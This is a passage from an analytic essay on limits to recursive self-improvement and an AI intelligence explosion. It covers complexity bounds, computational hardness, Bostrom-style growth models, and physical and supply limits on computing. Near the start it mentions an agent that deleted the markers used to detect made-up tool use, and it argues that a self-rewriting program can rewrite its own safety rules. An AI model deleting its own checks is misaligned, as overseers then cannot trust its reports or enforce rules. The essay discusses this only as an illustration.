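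The conjecture, even if true, concerns a stricter kind of self-improvement than an intelligence explosion requires. A system could write better training code and use it to train a successor without looking at its own parameters. Zhang and colleagues accept that a system doesn't need their structure if something outside it supplies its code, but they don't count such a system as fully autonomous. An AI company's computers can easily supply the code, so this lack of autonomy might not slow an intelligence explosion.

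The theory is more useful for showing that a program able to rewrite all of its own code can also rewrite any test or safety rule in that code. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rule is secure only if something outside the program enforces it. The agent that deleted the markers for detecting made-up tool use is a small example of what can happen without outside enforcement.

### Mahoney's bound

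The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million digits of π have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. A million random coin tosses have a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest way to describe them is usually to list them.

Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, lists among the arguments against recursive self-improvement that a program can't output a program of greater complexity, which isn't strictly true. Peter de Blanc replied with a counterexample, a series of numbered machines in which each builds the next. Only finitely many programs have a complexity at or below any given level, so somewhere in an endless series a machine must build one more complex than itself.

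But the complexity can rise only very slowly. Mahoney considers a series of programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, in which each program outputs a better one without any outside information. To describe the nth program, it is enough to give the first program and the number n. A number n takes about log₂ n bits to write down, so

complexity of Pₙ ≤ complexity of P₁ + roughly log₂ n

A million rounds of improvement can raise the complexity by only about 20 bits, and a billion rounds by about 30. Yampolskiy takes this to imply that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

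AlphaGo Zero is a good test of this claim. It uses no outside information once training starts, and if its random choices come from a fixed formula, anyone with the same starting program could in principle repeat the run exactly. A complete description of the trained player is therefore "run this program for 4.9 million games", and the number of games takes 23 bits to write down. The program went from random moves to superhuman play in three days, while its complexity increased by only about 23 bits.

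AlphaGo Zero changes its parameters but not its learning method, so Mahoney might object that it isn't recursively self-improving. However, *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes a message in which he concedes that his definitions don't distinguish a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary program that would do better with more time. He also excludes machine learning, because he says recursive self-improvement must not use outside information. Most machine learning relies on outside data, but self-play needs only the rules of the game, which AlphaGo Zero has from the start.

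The bound is correct, but low complexity doesn't imply low ability. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky illustrates this with a short program that simulates evolution as a contest among 10^44 organisms and prints the winner. However intricate the winner is, it has no more complexity than the program that specifies the contest. A few million random changes to the simulated biology would make the whole system much more complex, but probably wouldn't improve the winner. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, as a commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* points out. A program that finds a faster way to do the same job has improved, even if its complexity is unchanged.

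The bound does limit how many independent facts a closed system can hold. Such a system can't work out the results of a million coin tosses, which also follows from the data-processing inequality. A program has to be complex itself to learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity, as noted in another comment on the same post, but nobody needs a program that can do that. Yudkowsky guesses that the laws of physics might fit into about 500 bits. If so, a simple program could in principle work out a great deal from them.

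Mahoney lists a related argument, that an agent able to produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. Yampolskiy gives a version as a proof by contradiction. The proof assumes that a program can't solve a certain problem. If the program could rewrite itself and then solve the problem, it could have solved it all along, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof treats what a program could do eventually as something it can do already, however long it would take. In that sense, AlphaGo Zero was superhuman before it was trained, because it could have trained for three days before making its first move. Testing a better agent can also take much less intelligence than being one. For example, a simple program checks AlphaProof's proofs.

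Some closed loops stop improving almost immediately. Yampolskiy describes a program that optimises other programs for speed and then works on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more there would be nothing left to gain. The gains shrink because each pass applies the same techniques to code they have already improved. AlphaGo Zero kept improving for much longer because each new version played different games, which gave it something new to learn from.

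### Problems that take exponential time

For some problems, the best known methods take twice as many steps whenever the problem gets slightly larger. An example is finding the right combination of n yes-or-no choices when no method is faster than trying all 2ⁿ combinations. Each extra choice doubles the work, and 2²⁰ is roughly a million, so a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time.

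The table shows how much difference the same speed-up makes to other kinds of problem, for a computer that could previously solve problems up to size 60.

| Steps needed for size n | Largest size before | Largest size after a millionfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| n | 60 | 60,000,000 |
| n² | 60 | 60,000 |
| n³ | 60 | 6,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 60 | 80 |

Walsh uses computational complexity to argue against runaway growth. He says some problems would remain too hard even if machines improved exponentially. For example, if a problem's running time doubles each time the input grows by one, doubling computer speed every year would raise the largest manageable input size by only one a year. He also says that no improvement in machines will make an undecidable problem decidable.

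Walsh accepts that much of complexity theory is about the worst case and that AI often relies on heuristics, which usually work well but come with no guarantee. He adds that heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence won't be able to find good approximate answers to some kinds of problems.

In his reply to Walsh, Yampolskiy says that a machine doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to be superintelligent, since there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. This seems right, and it also applies to problems that take exponential time. People can't solve large ones exactly either, so a machine can be far better than people without exact solutions. For example, AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go, even though perfect play on a full-size board is probably far out of reach.

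Yampolskiy also suggests, less convincingly, that quantum computers, or machines that could compute what ordinary computers can't, might avoid the limits altogether. For a general search through the 2ⁿ combinations of n yes-or-no choices, the best quantum method still takes about 2^(n/2) steps. Making a quantum computer a million times faster would therefore let it handle only about 40 more choices in the same time, compared with about 20 more for an ordinary computer. Nobody knows how to build a machine that solves undecidable problems.

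Better algorithms can help much more than faster hardware. If an ordinary method takes 2^(n/2) steps instead of 2ⁿ for a problem with n choices, a computer that could handle 60 choices can handle 120. Doing this with the old method would require a computer about a billion billion times as fast. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can remove the exponential growth from the hardest of these problems, but nobody has proved it.

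The important question for an intelligence explosion is whether designing better AI is itself an exponential problem. Yampolskiy thinks creating a self-improving program is probably a computationally hard problem, because even simple versions of deciding how to divide up thinking time are hard. But a problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy in most cases that come up, so complexity theory can't replace measurements of how quickly ideas for better AI get harder to find.

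Yampolskiy also replies to Walsh's argument about diminishing returns by pointing out that a system's gains could shrink each time and still add up to unlimited growth, as in the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … But this sum takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and more than 272 million to pass 20. If each round of improvement takes the same time, such growth is far too slow to be an explosion.

### Whether better algorithms run out

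Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that an intelligent system can't improve very far by changing its algorithms alone. He starts from Nick Bostrom's model, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", its resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Benthall points out that if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear. This corresponds to a feedback exponent of −1 in the growth equation, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

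To find out whether recalcitrance is likely to rise, Benthall looks at prediction, which he considers essential to intelligence. He describes an ideal predictor using Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) · P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(D | H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(D) is their overall probability. Benthall identifies four ways in which a system could predict better:

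- It could calculate the formula more accurately, but only until the calculation is exact.
- It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start with a better prior. But the prior is whatever the system believes before it learns anything, so it has no intelligent way to improve it.
- It could get better data. Benthall sees no fixed limit here, but the system has to get the data from its surroundings.

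He concludes that a system would mainly need more hardware and better data, both of which depend on the outside world. If they become harder to obtain as the system grows, an intelligence explosion is unlikely.

The limits on accuracy and speed are real, but Benthall doesn't show that any system is close to them. Suppose an event has 100 possible causes, each present or absent. There are 2^100 combinations, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Practical systems have to approximate, which leaves a lot of room for better algorithms. Benthall's point about priors is true by definition, but he overlooks how researchers improve them. The learning rule that Oh, Farquhar and colleagues tuned on Atari games also worked on new games. In Benthall's terms, the system learned the rule from data, but the rule then gave it a better starting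 point for tasks it hadn't seen.

Recent progress in AI doesn't fit his emphasis on data and hardware very well. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, two years of progress has the same effect as nine times as many chips. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

However, these gains also depended on compute, because researchers need it to discover better methods and some methods help only when models are large. The highest estimates of algorithmic progress may also include better training data, which Benthall would count separately. The most direct test of his argument would be to measure how fast algorithms improve when a company's supply of chips and data stops growing, but nobody has done this yet.

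## Limits from physics

Physics limits how many steps a computer can take in a given time, whereas complexity theory deals with what it can do in a given number of steps. This physical limit matters because one argument for runaway growth depends on speed. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern AI chip completes more than a billion cycles in that time. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a neuron's signal and a chip's cycle do different amounts of work. Still, a machine able to do research might think fast enough to do years of human work in weeks.

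### The argument from speed

Solomonoff (1985) gave an early version of the argument in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, though he relied on falling computer prices rather than a comparison with neurons. He imagined a machine that matched a person in a few fields, including computer science. He argued that once people had built as many copies as there were human computer scientists, the cost of computing would halve every two years instead of every four.

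In his equations, c is the size of the research community, counting people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on machine researchers, and A is a constant that makes x double every four years when c is 1:

dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

More researchers make computing cheaper, which lets the same spending buy still more researchers. If a year's spending at first bought a tenth as much research capacity as the human community has, c would become infinite after about 11 years. Most of the growth comes at the end, since c takes almost ten years to reach 10 and passes 100 only about six weeks before it becomes infinite.

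Solomonoff warned that an infinity in an equation usually means the equation no longer applies. This one would probably fail before it reached infinity, because when c is 100, the cost of computing has to halve every 15 days, and no factory could bring new chips into production that quickly. He still thought the research community was very likely to expand a hundredfold.

Solomonoff's hardware forecast was fairly good. He guessed that a machine with the computing power of a human brain would cost about $10,000 by 2025. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) cites estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second for the brain. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), NVIDIA's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and sold for $30,000 in 2023. The estimates for the brain are very rough, but on these figures Solomonoff's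 price was too low by a factor of 3 to 30.

Hutter also quotes Yudkowsky's shorter version of the argument from 1996. If computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and the researchers run on the computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second one year, the third six months and the fourth three months, so all the doublings together take four years.

### Whether speed brings intelligence

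Walsh replies that a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess. People need years of experience and training as well as fast brains, and he doubts that a higher clock speed could replace that experience and training.

Yampolskiy objects that nobody has tried the experiment. He suggests that a dog might learn to play decent chess with thousands of years of training. He adds that an Intel 286, a 1980s processor, is too slow to recognise live speech but could if it ran faster. A faster 286 would still need a speech recognition program, so the example shows that speed can make an existing skill useful, but Walsh's dog doesn't know how to play chess.

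Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. If a simulated society and its entire world ran a thousand times faster, the inhabitants would notice no change unless they could see a clock outside the simulation. They would make the same discoveries in the same order, but people outside would see a thousand years of history in one year.

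A speed explosion could therefore make progress happen in less time even if no individual machine became more intelligent, provided that the machines could already do the research. A program that only plays Go does not meet that condition, however fast it runs.

The speed of its environment also limits what a faster agent can gain. Hutter points out that an agent running faster than its environment can think more about each observation but receives fewer observations per hour of its own time. This happens when a fast machine has to wait for a slow laboratory experiment. In AI research done in software, experiments run faster only if the computers running them are faster.

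### Heat from erased information

Computers give off the energy they use as heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release a minimum amount of heat.

Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and the computer resets it to 0. Two possible states of the cell have become one. The basic laws of physics don't allow two different complete states of the world to merge, so the difference between them must survive somewhere. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains that it usually ends up in the random motion of molecules. The heat released is at least

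E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvins, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each erased bit.

The bound applies only to operations that lose information. Flipping a bit loses nothing, because flipping it again restores the original. An AND gate does lose information, because it outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle do any calculation using only reversible steps. Lloyd notes that engineers have built reversible circuits that give off much less heat than ordinary ones, but a computer still has to erase information to correct random errors.

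Present machines use far more energy than Landauer's bound requires. By NVIDIA's specifications, 40,000 of its Rubin accelerators, the chips in its 2026 systems, can perform up to 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second on four-bit numbers during training. A 100-megawatt data centre running them at that rate would use 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation. If each operation erased one bit, that would be about 25 million times the minimum energy set by Landauer's bound.

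That figure covers the power for the whole data centre, which comes to 2,500 watts per accelerator. It assumes the chips run at their peak rate, which real programs seldom reach. NVIDIA gives a higher rate for running finished models, but Lockwood assumes this rate includes calculations the chip skips because the numbers are zero.

It is also unrealistic to assume that each operation erases only one bit. Ho and colleagues estimate that an efficient chip has to switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for each four-bit operation. The low figure comes from a compact multiplier circuit in which only a tenth of the transistors switch at a time, and the high figure allows for control circuits and other overheads. If 300 transistors switch and each switch erases one bit, the data centre uses about 83,000 times the minimum energy. The factor is about 830,000 for 30 transistors and 8,300 for 3,000.

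Ordinary electronics may never reach Landauer's minimum. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports measurements on the type of memory cell used in most computers. The cells gave off more heat than the minimum even when the researchers erased them extremely slowly. The cells' starting state was enough to keep the heat above the minimum, and the researchers expect the same problem in most modern circuits.

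### The nearer limit for present chips

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient chips could become with present technology. A transistor needs an energy barrier high enough to stop random heat from flipping it. They put the energy needed for each switch at 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, roughly 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum.

A chip also uses energy to charge and discharge the wires between its transistors, in proportion to their length and to the square of the voltage. Halving the voltage would save three quarters of this energy, but it would make "on" and "off" harder to tell apart. Transistors today run at about 0.7 volts. In theory they can switch at 0.036 volts, but Ho and colleagues considered 0.1 volts a more realistic minimum.

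They combined these energy requirements in a simulation that drew each uncertain quantity at random from its range. Their central estimate for the limit was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. After adjusting for the H100's use of 16-bit numbers, they found that this was 207 times the H100's efficiency.

| Assumption | Minimum energy per four-bit operation | Energy used by the Rubin data centre, compared with the minimum |
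|---|---|---|
| Landauer's bound, one erased bit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules | 25 million times |
| Landauer's bound, 300 erased bits | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules | 83,000 times |
| Ho and colleagues' estimate for present technology | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules | 340 times |

The gap appears to have grown from 207 to 340 since 2023, but the calculations differ. The H100 figure covers only the chip, and it assumes that a four-bit operation takes a sixteenth as much energy as a 16-bit one. The Rubin data centre performs only about nine times as many four-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. For 16-bit operations, the gap is about 180.

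In 2023, Ho and colleagues described training with four-bit numbers as a recent proposal, and NVIDIA now sells chips designed for it. A number needs at least one bit, so developers have already used up much of the possible saving from shorter numbers.

The energy efficiency of AI chips improves by about 40% a year, according to *AI energy use*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI. At that rate, closing the 180- to 340-fold gap to the estimated limit would take 15 to 17 years. The estimated limit could easily be five times too high or too low, which would shift the date by nearly five years in either direction. The estimate also excludes reversible circuits, optical connections, and chips that calculate inside their memory, any of which might allow further progress.

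None of these limits applies to better algorithms, which reduce the number of operations that a task needs.

### How fast matter can compute

Quantum mechanics sets another limit, on speed. To perform an operation, a computer has to change from one state to another that can be reliably distinguished from it. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a system with average energy E takes at least

t = πħ / 2E

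to do this, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The system can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. *Computational capacity of the universe* points out that dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each one becomes slower in proportion.

Lloyd applied the theorem to a computer weighing one kilogram. If all its mass became usable energy, E = mc² would give 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough for 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Nobody could build it with known technology. Its memory would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even with one error per ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

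*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity makes the limit about a thousand times lower for parallel calculations and a billion times lower for calculations done one step at a time.

Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and changed it 10¹⁵ times a second, the kilogram would perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. All the AI chips in the world in January 2026 could together perform roughly 1.5 × 10²² 16-bit operations a second, based on the estimate in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Even if each 16-bit operation counts as 10,000 simple steps, Lloyd's kilogram would be more than 60 trillion times as fast.

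### Signal delay

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. Ho and colleagues calculate that light travels 16 centimetres during one cycle of an H100. Parts of a machine that are further apart than that can't exchange messages within a single cycle.

The faster a machine thinks, the smaller it has to be to stay equally well coordinated. The fastest human nerves carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a computer that thought at human speed could be that wide and still match the brain's signal delay. A computer that thought a million times faster could be only 45 centimetres wide if its signal delay were to stay as short relative to its thinking speed.

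Signal delay matters little when a task splits into independent parts, such as a thousand separate experiments, but it matters more when every part has to wait for results from the others. Suppose two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart train a model together and exchange results after every step. A round trip takes at least 6.7 milliseconds, which adds little to a step that takes a second. If faster chips cut the calculation to one millisecond, training becomes about 130 times as fast instead of 1,000, because the data centres now spend most of each step waiting. Developers can reduce the waiting by exchanging results less often, but then each data centre works with older results from the other.

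Reading the memory of a very dense computer could also take a long time. Lloyd considers a computer that stores 10²³ bits on individual atoms. Reading them all through a single channel at 10¹² bits a second would take thousands of years, so reading them quickly would require an enormous number of channels.

### Why growth has to flatten

Solomonoff's equations reach infinity in finite time, as does the growth equation with a positive feedback exponent. Walsh gives a simpler example, 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite when t reaches 1.

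No computer can follow such a curve all the way, because its computing power is finite at any given time. A finite amount of energy allows only a finite number of operations per second, and a machine can't gather matter from further away than light can travel in the same time. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) cites Lloyd's estimate that the whole universe may have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits.

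The speed of light also rules out endless exponential growth. Once a civilisation's computers were as efficient as physics allows, it could add computing power only by using more matter. Even if it expanded at the speed of light, the volume within its reach would grow only with the cube of time. After 100 years of expansion, the next doubling would take 26 years, and after 1,000 years it would take 260.

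The forecaster Theodore Modis makes a more general argument in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He says that exponential growth in nature always turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped logistic curve. The equation is

dA/dt = rA(1 − A/K)

where r is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. When A is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. At half the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by half, and it approaches zero as A approaches K. Bacteria in a dish grow this way until they run short of food.

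Modis is right that growth must end, but we can't infer the height of the ceiling from the shape of the curve. Suppose A starts at 1, and K is either 1,000 or a million. When A has grown tenfold, the growth rate is 99% of its initial value if K is 1,000 and 99.999% if K is a million, a difference that would be hard to detect in real data. With the higher ceiling, A grows 500,000-fold before it reaches half of K, which takes only about 20 of the initial doubling times.

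The efficiency of computers has already grown by much more than that. Ho and colleagues cite figures showing that it doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and about every 2.7 years after that. The 36 doublings in the first period alone multiplied efficiency by about 70 billion. Solomonoff attributed falling prices to a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. Progress in one technology can level off while another takes over, so a logistic curve fitted to a single technology may set the ceiling far too low.

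An S-curve can also include an intelligence explosion as usually defined, because fitting years of progress into months doesn't require infinite growth. With a positive feedback exponent, each doubling would take less time than the last until growth neared the ceiling. Hutter thinks physics probably rules out a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. He adds that computers are so far from their limits that using the whole planet for computing would still reasonably approximate one.

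There could be a lower ceiling on intelligence itself. Walsh suggests that such a limit might emerge from the complexity of intelligence, much as people seem able to maintain only about 100 to 250 stable relationships. He sees no reason why human intelligence should be close to this limit, but little reason why it must be far below. Hutter discusses a measure of intelligence, defined as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, on which no agent can score above 1. He doubts that people are already near the maximum but can't rule it out. Physical limits on computation don't settle the question, because they don't determine how much intelligence each operation can produce.

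### Power, chips and building time

AI companies currently face much lower limits than those set by fundamental physics. They need chips, electricity and buildings, and can't get all of these as fast as they would like.

The Decoder reports that the world's AI chips in January 2026, equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice as much power as New York City uses. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Broadcom, for example, shipped about 800,000 TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were also more powerful.

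If AI's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and chip efficiency improves by 40% a year, its demand for electricity grows by nearly 80% a year. Starting from 10 gigawatts, AI would need all the electricity the world now generates, roughly 3,500 gigawatts on average, in about ten years. Growth in computing power must therefore slow before then unless chips improve faster or the world builds far more power stations. If chips reached the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimate, the power that now runs the equivalent of 15 million H100s could run the equivalent of about 3 billion.

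The main difficulty with electricity is getting enough of it in one place, not paying for it. Ho and colleagues calculated that the electricity to run an H100 chip for five years would cost about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price. Epoch AI finds that the record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Those data centres depended on sites, equipment and grid connections that companies had arranged earlier, so the trend doesn't show how quickly builders could respond to a sudden rise in demand. New power stations and chip factories usually take years to plan and build.

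The largest training runs are also growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year, while newly sold computing power grows 2.5-fold. If the largest run used 5% of the available compute today and both trends continued, the largest run would need all of it in a little over four years. Developers can delay this by training for longer or using numbers with fewer bits, but they can't keep extending runs or removing bits indefinitely.

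A self-improvement loop confined to software can make its programs more efficient without waiting for new chips. If its capability doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, while the computing power of newly sold chips, on the present trend, would grow only 2.5-fold. Almost all the gains would have to come from better algorithms, which the loop would have to find and test on a supply of chips growing by about 8% a month.
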